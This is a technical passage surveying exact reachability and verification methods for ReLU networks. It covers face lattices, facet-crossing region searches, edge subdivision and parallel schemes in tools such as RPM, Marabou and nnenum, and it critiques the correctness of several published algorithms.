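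A simpler test is to count the facets that two vertices share. If every vertex of a d-dimensional polytope lies on exactly d facets, two vertices form an edge if and only if they share d − 1 facets. Without that condition, the test can fail. Some five-dimensional polytopes have a square face that lies on four facets, and opposite corners of that square share all four without forming an edge.

The table also gives the facets for each new vertex. The point where an edge crosses the hyperplane lies on exactly the facets that both ends of the edge share, plus the new facet that the cut creates. In the earlier example, B and C share the right facet, so E lies on the right facet and the new one. C and D share the top facet, so F lies on the top facet and the new one. This gives the complete table for the triangle:

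| Facet | C (1, 1) | E (1, 0.5) | F (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| new | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom and left facets have no vertices on this side, so the program drops their rows. Vertices that already lie on the hyperplane keep their column and get a 1 in the new row.

Saving this memory means the program has to find the edges again before each cut, though it only has to test pairs of vertices with opposite signs. Cutting a five-dimensional box in half requires up to 256 tests to find the 16 edges that cross the cut, while the lattice already lists all 80 edges. Each test compares a few rows of zeros and ones, which takes far less time than solving an LP.

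Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* that an affine map changes only the coordinates of the vertices and leaves the table unchanged. If the map flattens the set, some of the mapped points are no longer vertices of the image. The table then describes the activation region rather than the flattened image, but this is still enough because the mapped points give the smallest and largest pre-activation, and a crossing point divides an edge and its image in the same ratio.

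### Skipping safe regions

The method in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* finds all inputs that lead to an unsafe output and uses them to retrain the network, so it doesn't need the safe pieces of the output. Before passing a set into the next layer, it over-approximates all the outputs that the set can produce. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe outputs, the method drops the set without splitting it further. Otherwise it continues with the exact analysis.

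The over-approximation also works with vertices. If a neuron's pre-activation x ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the program encloses the ReLU graph in a parallelogram between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). One passes through the origin and the other lies −ul/(u − l) above it. Each vertex therefore gives two points, one on each line. With k such neurons, 32 vertices would become 32 · 2ᵏ points.

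The program stores these points in a form that Yang and colleagues call a V-zono. It consists of base vertices, which lie halfway between the two lines, and one vector for each enclosed neuron. Each point is a base vertex plus or minus each vector, so 32 base vertices and 100 vectors represent 32 · 2¹⁰⁰ points. The program can find the minimum of a linear function a·y over all these points without listing them. It computes a·c for each base vertex c and a·v for each vector v, then subtracts the sum of the absolute values of the a·v from the smallest a·c.

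Their example starts with the triangle (−1, 2), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and encloses the ReLU of the first coordinate, which ranges from −1 to 1. The three base vertices are (−0.25, 2), (−0.25, 0) and (0.75, 0), and the only vector is (0.25, 0). Adding the vector to each base vertex and subtracting it from each gives six points, two of which are not vertices of the resulting shape. The program keeps these redundant points because removing them would require a separate algorithm.

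When an unsafe set is defined by several linear conditions, an output set is safe if all its points violate the same condition. The paper's formula for a single condition supports that test. In the full procedure as described, however, a set counts as unsafe if some vertex meets all the conditions and safe otherwise. Taken literally, this check can miss a violation. For example, the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) passes through the unsafe strip |y₁| ≤ 0.25, although neither endpoint lies in it.

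The program also uses depth-first search, as nnenum does. Yang and colleagues report that their combined method takes about a fifth of the time and half the memory of the purely exact analysis. These savings apply only if the user has specified unsafe outputs in advance and does not need the rest of the reachable set.

All three representations are available in Veritex, an open-source Python tool. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues presented it in *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks* at a workshop on formal verification. According to the *Veritex* documentation, the tool reads networks in PyTorch or ONNX format and properties in the standard VNN-LIB format. It can compute the exact output set or an over-approximation, find the complete set of unsafe inputs, and plot output sets in two or three dimensions. It can also repair a network and save the result.

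### Finding edges from the vertices alone

Zago and colleagues store only the list of vertices and recompute the edges in each layer. Two vertices form an edge exactly when no convex combination of the vertices that leaves out one of the two equals their midpoint. The method checks this for every pair by solving a small optimisation problem, in which one binary variable selects the vertex to leave out.

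That amounts to 496 problems for the 32 vertices of a five-dimensional box, only 80 of which find an edge. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of vertices, so this approach works only if each polytope has few of them. Zago and colleagues also tested an approximate version, which replaces all the pieces after each layer with their convex hull. They expected it to be faster than the exact version, but it was slower. The reason can be seen in the number of vertices at the first three layers of one ACAS Xu network:

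| Layer | Exact: pieces | Exact: vertices in total | Approximate: pieces | Approximate: vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 42 | 580 | 1 | 323 |
| 3 | 149 | 2,502 | 1 | 313,286 |

At layer 3, the exact pieces have about 17 vertices each, and together they have roughly 20,000 pairs if they are all of average size. The single convex hull has about 49 billion pairs. For vertex-based methods, merging pieces can increase the work even though it reduces the number of sets.

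The exact algorithm as printed can miss vertices in three or more dimensions. It finds the edges of the polytope that enters a layer, adds the points where those edges cross any of the hyperplanes zᵢ = 0, adds the origin if it lies inside the polytope, and sorts the points by their signs. These points are enough in two dimensions. In higher dimensions, the pieces can also have vertices where a face of dimension two or more meets several hyperplanes at once.

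If three ReLUs are applied to the cube in which z₁, z₂ and z₃ each range from −1 to 1, the part of the cube with no negative coordinates is a smaller cube with eight vertices. The algorithm finds only five of them: (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and the origin. It misses (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the five vertices' convex hull contains only half of the smaller cube's volume. The pieces with other signs do not fill the gap, because the ReLUs flatten them onto the sides of the smaller cube. The computed set therefore omits some outputs the network can produce, such as (0.9, 0.1, 0.1).

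The proof's induction over the hyperplanes is wrong because it covers only the edges of the original polytope. Each cut creates new edges, which later hyperplanes may cross. The face lattice handles this correctly because it gains the new edges after each cut. In the cube, the cut along z₂ = 0 creates an edge from (1, 0, −1) to (1, 0, 1), and the cut along z₃ = 0 then crosses it at (1, 0, 0). The incidence matrix also works if the program updates it after every neuron.

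This weakens the experimental results. Zago and colleagues tested Property 1 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a 24-hour limit for each. Their exact algorithm returned "holds" for 43 networks and ran out of time on the other two. A reimplementation of Xiang and colleagues' 2017 method finished on none. But if the program follows the published algorithm, it may omit outputs, so a "holds" result would not prove the property. Missing vertices would also make the vertex counts in the table too low and reduce the running time. The experiments did not include star sets or face lattices, so they don't show how the method compares with faster exact methods.

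### The number of pieces stays the same

Storing the faces saves work on each cut but does not reduce the number of regions. The small benchmark networks have only two or three inputs, so their regions usually have small lattices, but the face-lattice method still has to construct all 192,709 output pieces of N4.

Once a program has computed the pieces of the reachable set, it can reuse them to check other properties with the same inputs. Properties 1 and 2 of ACAS Xu share an input box, so they also share activation regions and a reachable set. A running time for Property 2 alone therefore means little unless readers know whether it includes computing that set.

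## Finding regions by crossing from one to the next

Methods based on star sets and face lattices find activation regions by splitting the input set at one neuron after another. A facet-crossing search instead computes one region for all layers at once, then crosses each of its facets into the neighbouring regions.

### The steps of the search

The search needs one input to start from:

1. Run the network on that input and note which neurons are active. This gives the activation pattern.
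2. Pull every neuron's pre-activation back to the input space and write one inequality per neuron. Add the inequalities of the input set.
3. Remove the redundant inequalities. Each one that remains defines a facet of the region.
4. For each facet that doesn't lie on the boundary of the input set, work out the activation pattern on the other side.
5. Add every new pattern to a queue. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2, or stop if the queue is empty.

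For example, the earlier network with a bent boundary has the pre-activations x₁, −x₁ and x₂ in its first layer and the single neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1) in its second. Both inputs range from −1 to 1. At the input (0.5, 0.25), the four pre-activations are 0.5, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.25, so the pattern is 1010, where 1 stands for active. The neurons give the inequalities x₁ ≥ 0 (twice, from the first two neurons), x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. These bound a triangle, so the four sides of the input square are redundant.

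| Pattern | Region | New patterns across its facets |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | triangle (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0110, 1000, 1011 |
| 0110 | triangle (0, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) | 0100, 0111 |
| 1000 | lower right quarter of the square | none |
| 1011 | triangle (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | none |
| 0100 | lower left quarter of the square | none |
| 0111 | triangle (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (0, 1) | none |

The queue is then empty, and the search has found all six regions. Crossing the line x₁ = 0 changes two digits at once, because two neurons have their boundary there.

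### Why no region is missed

If the input set is convex, a search that crosses facets can get from any region to any other. A straight line from a point inside one region to a point inside another stays in the input set. With d inputs, facets have dimension d − 1, and a tiny shift of the end point makes the line avoid all the places where regions meet in fewer dimensions. The line then crosses between regions only through facets, so the search can follow it. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AffineLens* for the hyperplanes of one layer inside a convex polytope.

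For other input sets, the interior has to be connected, or the search needs a starting point in each part of it. It isn't enough for the set itself to be connected, because two squares that touch only at a corner form a connected set but share no facet for the search to cross.

The routes between regions are short compared with the number of regions. Gaines and Bi prove that if a network has ℓ layers of at most m neurons, any two regions are at most (m + 1)^ℓ crossings apart, however many inputs there are. For four layers of 16 neurons, the bound is 83,521. Their trained networks of this size with five inputs had five million regions on average, but the greatest distance between two regions was about 71 crossings.

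### The record of visited patterns

Every interior facet borders two regions, so the search reaches it twice. Gaines and Bi also prove that a region has at most 2d facets on average, regardless of the network's width and depth. In their largest networks the average was 9.8, close to the limit of 10 for five inputs. At that average, searching five million regions takes about 49 million crossings. Roughly nine out of ten lead to a region that the search has already found, so it needs a record of visited patterns to finish.

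The record takes one bit per neuron for each region. Vincent and Schwager (2020) point out in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* that everything else about a finished region, including its inequalities and affine map, can go to external storage. A pattern for an ACAS Xu network takes 38 bytes, so a million regions need about 38 MB. In the extended version, which has the same title, Vincent and Schwager (2022) put the number of regions at 10⁵ to 10⁶ even for networks with a few hundred neurons. Memory is not a problem at that scale, but it would be at the 20 billion regions that the formula of Hanin and Rolnick allows for a network the size of ACAS Xu, where the patterns alone would fill about 760 GB.

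A depth-first splitting method doesn't need this record, because the two sides of a cut never lead to the same region. The program can discard each region once it has processed it.

### Reachable Polyhedral Marching

Most of RPM's computation is in step 3. To test whether the inequality aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ is redundant, RPM removes it from the list and solves an LP to maximise aᵢ·x subject to the others. If the maximum is at most bᵢ, the inequality is redundant. In the worst case this takes one LP per inequality, or 310 for a region of an ACAS Xu network.

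A preliminary test avoids most of these LPs. It computes the smallest box around the region, with two LPs per input, and discards every inequality that holds strictly throughout the box. Vincent and Schwager report that this removes about 90% of the redundant inequalities. For a network with five inputs, a region with 10 facets among 310 inequalities would then need about 50 LPs: 10 for the box, 30 for the remaining redundant inequalities, and 10 for the facets.

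Star-set splitting can need up to 600 LPs per path, but paths share their early steps. RPM starts from scratch in every region, so which approach solves fewer LPs depends on how much the regions have in common.

Once RPM has a region Ax ≤ b and the network's affine map y = Mx + d on it, it can compute reachable sets in both directions. Forwards, the region and the map already give the output piece. Backwards, the preimage of an output set Ey ≤ f consists of all inputs that lead into it, and substituting for y gives

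Ax ≤ b and EMx ≤ f − Ed.

The preimage within one region is thus a polytope described by a longer list of inequalities, and solving one LP shows whether it is empty. The whole preimage is the union of these polytopes over all regions.

The same calculation works for a system that evolves over time. If a network predicts a pendulum's next state from its current one, chaining 50 copies predicts the state 50 steps later. The chain is also a ReLU network, so RPM can search its regions directly instead of computing a reachable set after every step. Vincent and Schwager computed the forward and backward reachable sets over 50 steps in 87 seconds on a laptop.

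The 2022 version uses preimages to find regions of attraction, which are sets of starting states from which a system settles into a given equilibrium. It starts with a small set around the equilibrium and enlarges it by repeatedly taking preimages. In general, a preimage can consist of several separate parts, so RPM has to search the entire input set to find them all. If the network is a homeomorphism, a continuous function with a continuous inverse, the preimage of a connected set is also connected, and the search can stay inside it. Vincent and Schwager found that several networks had this property without being trained to have it. Using this property made the computation 16 times faster in one example, a learned model of an oscillator. Their largest example, a system that steers an aircraft along a runway from camera images, had about 100,000 regions.

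RPM produces complete output pieces from the start, so it can stop at the first violation, and an interrupted run still leaves a usable part of the reachable set. On ACAS Xu, it found unsafe inputs many times faster than the layer-by-layer method Vincent and Schwager chose for comparison, but took about twice as long to prove a network safe. Early stopping is an advantage over programs that finish each layer before starting the next, but not over depth-first programs such as nnenum, although Vincent and Schwager present it as an advantage over layer-by-layer methods in general.

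### Relucent and AffineLens

Gaines and Bi wrote their program, which *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) calls Relucent, to study how regions fit together. It searches the whole input space, including unbounded regions, and stores a graph with one node per region and one link per shared facet. For each neuron in each region, it relaxes the neuron's inequality by 1 and solves an LP to find the furthest point in that direction. If that point violates the original inequality, the neuron defines a facet. Relaxing the inequality instead of removing it keeps the LP bounded and reduces rounding errors. With 64 neurons and five million regions, the search solves about 320 million LPs. The largest searches took up to twelve hours on 32 processors.

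AffineLens combines facet crossing with the layer-by-layer approach. It first searches for the regions that the first layer creates in the input box. Within each of these parent regions, it runs a separate search for the regions that the second layer creates, and so on through the later layers. Inside a parent region, the boundaries of the next layer's neurons never bend, and the record of visited regions has to cover only one parent at a time.

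For each region, AffineLens computes the centre of the largest ball that fits inside. This takes one LP, which maximises the radius r under the constraints

aᵢ·x + ‖aᵢ‖r ≤ bᵢ,

where ‖aᵢ‖ is the length of the vector aᵢ. A positive radius proves that the region has volume. The program also solves up to one LP for each region and each hyperplane that cuts the parent, to find the neighbours. For a single layer of 64 neurons with 2,149,855 regions, that could mean 138 million LPs.

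| Program | Inputs | Layers × neurons | Searched set | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relucent | 4 | 4 × 16 | whole space | 624,000 (average) |
| Relucent | 5 | 3 × 16 | whole space | 1.78 million (average) |
| Relucent | 5 | 4 × 16 | whole space | 5.03 million (average) |
| AffineLens | 3 | 4 × 32 | box from −1 to 1 | 102,922 |
| AffineLens | 4 | 4 × 32 | box from −1 to 1 | 2,294,901 |
| AffineLens | 5 | 1 × 64 | box from −1 to 1 | 2,149,855 |

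A few million regions seem to be the practical limit for both programs. Gaines and Bi also tried a network with eight inputs and one layer of 128 neurons, trained to predict house prices, and stopped the search after eight million regions. The formula for r(n, d) gives about 1.5 trillion regions for hyperplanes in general position, so the search had found roughly one region in 190,000.

Wei and colleagues use AffineLens to compare architectures rather than verify properties. The program handles batch normalisation, average pooling, convolutions and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. In one comparison, a trained network with four residual connections had 21,263 regions, while the same design without them had 7,026. AffineLens returns each region with a point inside it. The activation pattern at that point determines the region's affine map, so computing the output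 pieces would take little extra work.

### Boundaries that coincide

Gaines and Bi assume general position, which means that at most d neuron boundaries meet at any point and every facet belongs to exactly one neuron. Neighbouring patterns therefore differ in exactly one digit. Randomly chosen weights satisfy this assumption with probability 1, but structured weights often don't. The worked example violates it because its first two neurons share the boundary x₁ = 0.

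Their redundancy test would fail on this network. In the starting triangle, the first two neurons both require x₁ ≥ 0. If the program relaxes one of these inequalities, the other still holds, so both appear redundant. The search never crosses the line x₁ = 0 and ends with three regions instead of six. If the program removes duplicates first, it finds the facet, but it must then flip both neurons to cross it. Flipping only the first gives the pattern 0010, which requires both x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 0. This leaves only a line segment, and a program that keeps only regions with volume would discard it and miss the left half of the square.

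Flipping every neuron that shares the facet is correct within one layer of one parent region, because all the pre-activations are affine there. An affine function that is zero on the facet but not everywhere changes sign across it. Yarbrough and colleagues use this rule in Hyperlyve, which also searches layer by layer and runs in parallel.

The rule can fail across layers. Suppose the second layer also contained the neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂). Its pre-activation is x₁ on the right half of the square and −x₁ on the left half, so it is zero on the line x₁ = 0 but positive on both sides. The neuron shares the facet but must not flip. Other neurons have a pre-activation that is zero throughout one region and becomes positive or negative in the next, when an earlier neuron switches on. Vincent and Schwager say such cases are common in practice. RPM therefore goes through the layers in order and recomputes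 the inequalities as it updates the pattern. In 2020, they summarised the rule as making an affected neuron inactive if its new inequality is trivial, and flipping it otherwise. Taken literally, this would wrongly switch off ReLU(h₁ + h₂). The safe rule is to check the sign of the new pre-activation just beyond the facet. The 2022 version adds a formal proof that the main algorithm is correct.

Boundaries can also meet at one point without sharing a facet. Yarbrough and colleagues train networks as Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system returns to its equilibrium. Such a function must be zero at the equilibrium, here the origin, and positive everywhere else. A piecewise-linear function can do this only if the origin is a vertex of its regions, so they set all first-layer biases to zero, which makes every first-layer hyperplane pass through the origin. With 24 neurons and three inputs,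 24 planes meet there, whereas at most three planes in general position meet at any point. The 24 planes create at most 554 regions, compared with 2,325 in general position.

In tests by Yarbrough and colleagues, RPM returned incorrect results on two networks of this kind, which they attribute to the many hyperplanes through the origin. They report no errors for Relucent, even though it assumes general position. This is plausible because, if no two hyperplanes coincide, each facet still belongs to one neuron and a single flip is enough to cross it. The assumption would matter more for a method that recognises edges by counting shared facets.

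Rounding can also make a list of regions incomplete when the weights are in general position. One layer of 16 neurons with five inputs then creates exactly 6,885 regions. Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87, so at least one of their searches must have missed at least one region. With three inputs, they report an average of 696.8 instead of 697. The missing regions were probably too small for the LP solver's tolerance. Missing one region in several thousand hardly affects their statistics, but a safety proof has to cover every region.

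### Subdividing edges on a GPU

Arturs Berzins, in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023), goes back to cutting neuron by neuron, but keeps only vertices and edges. The method starts with those of the input box and handles each neuron in three steps:

1. Compute the neuron's pre-activation at every vertex.
2. Split every edge whose ends have opposite signs at the point where the pre-activation is zero. The pre-activation is affine along each edge, because earlier neurons have already split the edge wherever it bends.
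3. Connect two new vertices by an edge if they lie on the same two-dimensional face.

For the last step, each vertex has a list of signs showing whether it lies on the positive side, on the negative side or on the boundary of each neuron processed so far. Comparing these lists shows which vertices share a face. The method is similar to cutting a face lattice, but it stores only vertices and edges and processes all regions together.

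None of these steps needs an LP. Each applies the same short calculation to every vertex or edge, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process large arrays of them at once. A facet-crossing search is much harder to run this way, because it maintains a queue and solves LPs that take different amounts of time. However, all the vertices have to be in memory together, and a box with d inputs starts with 2ᵈ of them.

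The vertices are enough to find the exact range of each output, but they are less convenient for questions about whole regions. Yarbrough and colleagues couldn't use the method for their stability proofs because it doesn't produce the inequalities that define each region. A program could recover the inequalities by grouping the vertices using their signs and converting each group, but that conversion is the facet enumeration that other methods are meant to avoid.

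### Lines and planes through the input space

The geometry is much simpler if a question concerns only a line or a plane. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur's tool SyReNN (2021) computes a network's exact regions on a line segment or on a polygon in a plane.

On a segment, each region is an interval, so the program only needs a sorted list of points. For each neuron, it computes the pre-activation at all these points and inserts a new point wherever the sign changes between two neighbouring points. In the worked example, the segment from (−1, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) has breakpoints at x₁ = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which divide it into four intervals. In a plane, each region is a polygon, which the program stores as an ordered list of corners. Consecutive corners form the edges, so the program can cut a polygon by going around it once. The number of inputs hardly matters because it affects only the first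 layer's calculations, so such an analysis is possible even for image networks.

The result is exact for the slice but doesn't cover any other inputs. The segment above misses both lower quarters of the square, for example, and any violation there would go unnoticed. Some questions concern only a line, though. Integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each input contributes to an output, averages the network's gradient along the straight line from a reference input to the actual one. Programs usually estimate this average from sample points. The gradient is constant on each interval, so SyReNN can compute the average exactly by weighting each interval's gradient by the interval's length.

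## Dividing the computation among processors

A program can spread exact analysis over many processors because, once a neuron has split a set, the two parts can be processed independently. To take a part through the rest of the network, a worker (one process or thread) needs only the network's weights and the data that describe that part. For Yang and colleagues, these data are a region, a matrix M and a vector d. For a star set, they are the centre, the basis and the inequalities. The reachable set is the union of all the resulting pieces, so the order in which workers finish them doesn't matter. Bak and colleagues justify their parallel program on the grounds that it explores the same sets in a different order.

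A few operations make the parts of the computation depend on each other. The compromise method of Tran and colleagues, which merges polytopes into boxes, has to compare all the polytopes of a layer before it can group them, so no worker can start the next layer until all have finished the current one. Their deletion of subsets doesn't cause this delay, because it compares only the two pieces produced by a single cut. In a search for violations, the worker that finds one has to signal the others to stop. In a facet-crossing search, the workers have to share a record of visited regions.

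Each part also has to pass through the layers in order, so the independence of the parts doesn't speed up the work on any one of them. The computation starts with one set, and each cut turns one set into two. Eight workers therefore can't all be busy until there have been at least three rounds of cuts, and 90 workers need at least seven.

When there are fewer sets than workers, the tests on a single set can be split among the workers. The two LPs that bound one neuron don't depend on those for the other neurons in the layer, so a star entering a layer of 50 neurons requires up to 100 LPs that could run at the same time. This parallelism matters most for image networks, where a layer has thousands of entries. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, the max-pooling and ReLU layers of VGG19 took most of the analysis time because analysing them requires solving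 LPs. All the schemes below divide the sets rather than the LPs.

### A parallel loop in every layer

Tran and colleagues give each set that enters a layer to a worker, wait for all the results, and then start the next layer:

```
sets = [input set]
for each layer:
    parallel for each S in sets:
        pass S through all neurons of the layer
    sets = all sets that the workers return
```

The first of two algorithms by Yang and colleagues does the same with face lattices. The ImageStar paper also describes this scheme, but its printed pseudocode parallelises the loop over the layers, which cannot work because each layer needs the previous layer's output.

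The weakness is that workers must wait at the end of every layer for the slowest one to finish. Suppose four workers receive four sets, three of which take one second each while the fourth takes nine. The layer takes nine seconds, although a perfect division of the 12 seconds of work would take three. The idle workers can't start on the next layer, because the loop doesn't begin that layer until the last set is ready.

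Early layers also have too few sets to keep every worker busy. In the ACAS Xu network that Zago and colleagues traced, one set entered the first layer, 42 the second and 149 the third. With 90 workers, 89 would be idle in the first layer and 48 in the second. The effect on total running time is limited, because the last layers, which have the most sets, usually take most of the time. The interval method of Tran and colleagues gains nothing from this loop, because it passes a single box from layer to layer. Extra cores slowed it down, because Matlab took longer to start the workers than to do the analysis.

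Yang and colleagues met another problem when they programmed the loop in Python. Its multiprocessing package copies the main process's memory to the workers each time a parallel loop starts, which is once per layer. The amount copied grows with the number of polytopes the main process holds. This is a fault of the software rather than the method, but any version of the scheme has to keep all of a layer's sets in memory at once, and collect and redistribute them at every layer.

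### Handing out the sets once

The second algorithm of Yang and colleagues avoids the repeated copying. It computes the first j layers, gives each resulting set to a worker, and lets the worker take that set through the rest of the network:

```
sets = result of layers 1 to j
parallel for each S in sets:
    pass S through layers j + 1 to the last
join all results
```

(As printed, the second stage starts at layer j instead of j + 1, which would apply layer j twice.) The program copies its memory only once, when it holds fewer polytopes than it will later. Yang and colleagues report that this version is faster than the first.

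A worker now waits only at the end, but the wait can be long. A set that looks small after layer j may later split into thousands of pieces, while another never splits again. If seven sets need 1 second each and an eighth needs 13, four workers sharing the work evenly would finish in 5 seconds. With this scheme they need at least 13, because a single worker must process the longest set. The program also can't work out an even division beforehand, since the work depends on how many regions each set contains, and counting those exactly is #P-hard.

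The choice of j affects how evenly the work is divided. If j is small, there are few sets, and one of them may contain most of the work. Increasing j produces more, smaller sets, but the program spends longer on the first stage and has more to copy. The published pseudocode gives no rule for choosing j. It would be reasonable to continue until there are many more sets than workers, so that a worker with easy sets can take on extra ones. In the network that Zago and colleagues traced, stopping after the first layer would give each of eight workers about five sets, and stopping after the second would give each about 19.

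No single value of j suits every problem. Tran and colleagues found only 16 polytopes in the output set of one ACAS Xu network for Property 4. If the number of sets never exceeds 16 during the computation, a machine with 32 workers can use at most half of them, whatever j is. In a network with one hidden layer, all the cuts happen in that layer, so there is almost no work left to share out afterwards.

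### Cutting the input set in advance

For N2 to N4, which have one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues instead divided the input set into its 1,024 parts before the analysis began:

```
cut the input set into k parts
parallel for each part P:
    run the complete analysis on P
join all results
```

Dividing the input set among workers is possible with any existing program, even one written for a single processor. All workers have something to do from the start and never exchange data. The results can also be reused. Yang and colleagues suggest cutting a wide input range into small parts and storing the reachable set of each, so that a question about a smaller input set can be answered by looking up the parts that contain it.

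How many extra pieces this creates depends on where the cuts run. Take the earlier example with six activation regions in the square from −1 to 1, where the upper two quarters each split into two triangles and the lower two stay whole. Two ways of cutting this square into four equal parts give very different amounts of work:

| Cuts made in advance | Pieces in each part | Total |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 |
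| x₁ = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |

The first set of cuts follows boundaries that the network already has, so it creates no extra pieces. The second set cuts every region in two. It divides the work evenly, but each worker has three pieces to compute, more than the busiest worker had with the first set, so an even load does not guarantee a good division.

Advance cuts also make the program repeat tests across parts. It would otherwise test the first neuron of N3 on only one set, but with the cuts it tests each of the 500 neurons on at least 1,024 sets. That makes at least 512,000 tests, even if no neuron splits a set. The repetition matters less in a network with many more regions than parts, because most of the tests would be necessary anyway.

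Cutting a box evenly works poorly when there are many inputs. Halving every side gives 32 parts for five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 28 by 28 image. Halving only a few sides gives fewer parts, but may hardly change which neurons can switch.

The number of parts may also need tuning for each problem. Bak and colleagues note that ERAN, a verifier that combines over-approximations with mixed-integer programs, used a hand-written strategy for Property 9 of ACAS Xu that first split the input box into 6,300 regions. They could measure ERAN's running time with this number, but not the time someone had spent finding it.

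### Splitting again when time runs out

Marabou, a complete verifier and the successor to Reluplex, cuts a problem in advance and then cuts it again where that proves necessary. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, call the method Split-and-Conquer:

```
queue = N0 sub-problems, each with time limit T
while the queue is not empty:
    take a sub-problem and its time limit t
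    try to solve it within t
    if it has an unsafe output: stop and report it
    if time runs out:
        split it into N parts, each with limit F × t
        add the parts to the queue
report that the property holds
```

Workers can take sub-problems from the queue independently. A parallel version can't stop just because the queue is empty, since another worker may still be processing a sub-problem that will time out and produce new ones.

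When a call times out, the work done on that sub-problem is lost. Wu and colleagues prove that fewer than one call in N times out when the property holds and N is at most N0. For N0 = N, they represent the problems as a tree in which every split problem has N branches. A tree with s split problems has Ns + 1 problems in total, so fewer than 1/N of them are split.

This bounds the number of wasted calls, but not the wasted time. Suppose the program halves a problem and allows ten seconds for each half. One half takes a second. The other half times out and is split into two parts, which take a second each. Only one of the four calls timed out, which is consistent with the bound, but that call used ten of the thirteen seconds. Exact analysis by splitting doesn't waste this time, because it can pass a half-finished set to another processor with all the cuts already made.

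Marabou can divide a problem by splitting the range of an input or fixing the sign of a neuron. A simple rule for inputs is to halve the widest range, which works reasonably well for ACAS Xu. With hundreds of inputs, halving one range rarely determines the sign of any neuron, so splitting on a neuron's sign is more useful.

The choice of neuron affects both the total work and its balance. Wu and colleagues compare a neuron whose two cases take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose cases take 150 and 160. The total is 310 seconds either way, but two workers need 300 seconds for the first and 160 for the second. To guess which neurons split evenly, they use a quantity called polarity. If a neuron's pre-activation ranges from a < 0 to b > 0, its polarity is

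(a + b)/(b − a).

A neuron's polarity is zero when its input range is symmetric around zero, and 0.8 when the range is −1 to 9. With the second range, the inactive case fixes the output at zero, while the active case still leaves a range from 0 to 9, so the active case is probably much harder. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer neurons with polarities near zero. They also prefer neurons in early layers, because fixing those tightens the bounds of more neurons in later layers.

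They also found that after many splits, one or both of the new sub-problems can take about as long to solve as the original, or longer. Marabou is designed to settle a problem without visiting every region, and a split may not make this easier. Yang and colleagues found that the parallel mode was sensitive to its settings and that the best values differed between networks. With the default settings, it was slower than ordinary Marabou on Properties 3 and 4.

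*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current design, which keeps the same structure. The program divides the problem again as workers become idle, and by default it splits on inputs only if there are at most ten of them. It also has a portfolio mode, in which every worker tries to solve the same problem with a different random seed, and one may find the answer early. Portfolio mode has no counterpart in exact set computation, where every worker would produce the same pieces. Marabou 2.0 can write a proof that a property holds, which a separate program can check, but in the 2024 version this did not yet work in parallel mode.

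### A shared pool of unfinished sets

The program of Bak and colleagues, nnenum, doesn't need a good division at the start because it keeps correcting the division as it goes. Every worker has its own list of unfinished sets and follows them depth first. From time to time it publishes the length of its list, and if another worker has run out, it moves some of its own sets to a shared queue:

```
each worker, until no unfinished sets remain:
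    if its own list is empty:
        take a set from the shared queue
    otherwise:
        take the set that is furthest through the network
        pass it through one neuron
        put the resulting one or two sets back
    from time to time:
        publish the length of its own list
        if another worker has none,
            move some sets to the shared queue
```

Bak and colleagues call this work stealing, although in the usual form an idle worker takes tasks directly from a busy one, and here the busy workers give some away. The advantage is that each worker mostly uses its own list and accesses the shared queue only when one of the workers needs tasks.

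Each unit of work processes one set at one neuron. As soon as a set splits, one part can go to another worker, so a large set doesn't hold up the whole computation as it does when workers receive whole sets. In the example with one 13-second set, the other three workers would finish their sets and then receive pieces of the long one, provided it splits early enough. If it passes through the rest of the network without splitting, its work can't be shared, but it also produces only one output piece.

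When a worker gives away a set that has just left the first layer, it can keep the receiver busy longer, because the set may still split many times. A set near the output is finished almost at once, so the receiver is soon idle again. With depth-first search, the sets that have waited longest are usually the least advanced, so they are the natural ones to give away.

Sending a star to another processor takes little communication in a network the size of ACAS Xu. In a layer of 50 neurons, the centre and the five basis vectors contain 300 numbers, and at most 310 inequalities with six numbers each add another 1,860. The star therefore takes up about 17 kB in double precision. Frequent exchanges would be much slower for VGG19, where even a star with a single basis image needs about 52 MB.

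Each cut puts one part on the list while the worker continues with the other, so a path through 300 neurons leaves at most 300 sets on the list. Bak and colleagues followed 484,555 paths for Property 2 on one ACAS Xu network. On the same problem, a layer-by-layer program might have to hold hundreds of thousands of sets by the last layer.

This scheme makes the program more complicated. Workers have to publish their list lengths often enough that no worker stays idle for long, but not so often that they interfere with each other. The program also has to detect when it has finished. As with Marabou's queue, an empty shared queue isn't enough to show this, because another worker may still have sets on its own list.

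### Searching inside parent regions

A facet-crossing search is harder to divide than a splitting method because two workers that search the same network from different starting points will eventually reach the same regions. To detect this overlap, they must check a shared record at every crossing, which would mean about 49 million lookups in the largest searches of Gaines and Bi.

Yarbrough and colleagues avoid the common record in Hyperlyve by searching inside one parent region at a time, as AffineLens does. Regions with different parents can overlap only along their boundaries, so workers searching inside different parents never reach the same region.

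The search inside one parent region goes as follows:

1. Pull the hyperplanes of the next layer back to the parent.
2. Find one region, note its activation pattern and put it in a local queue.
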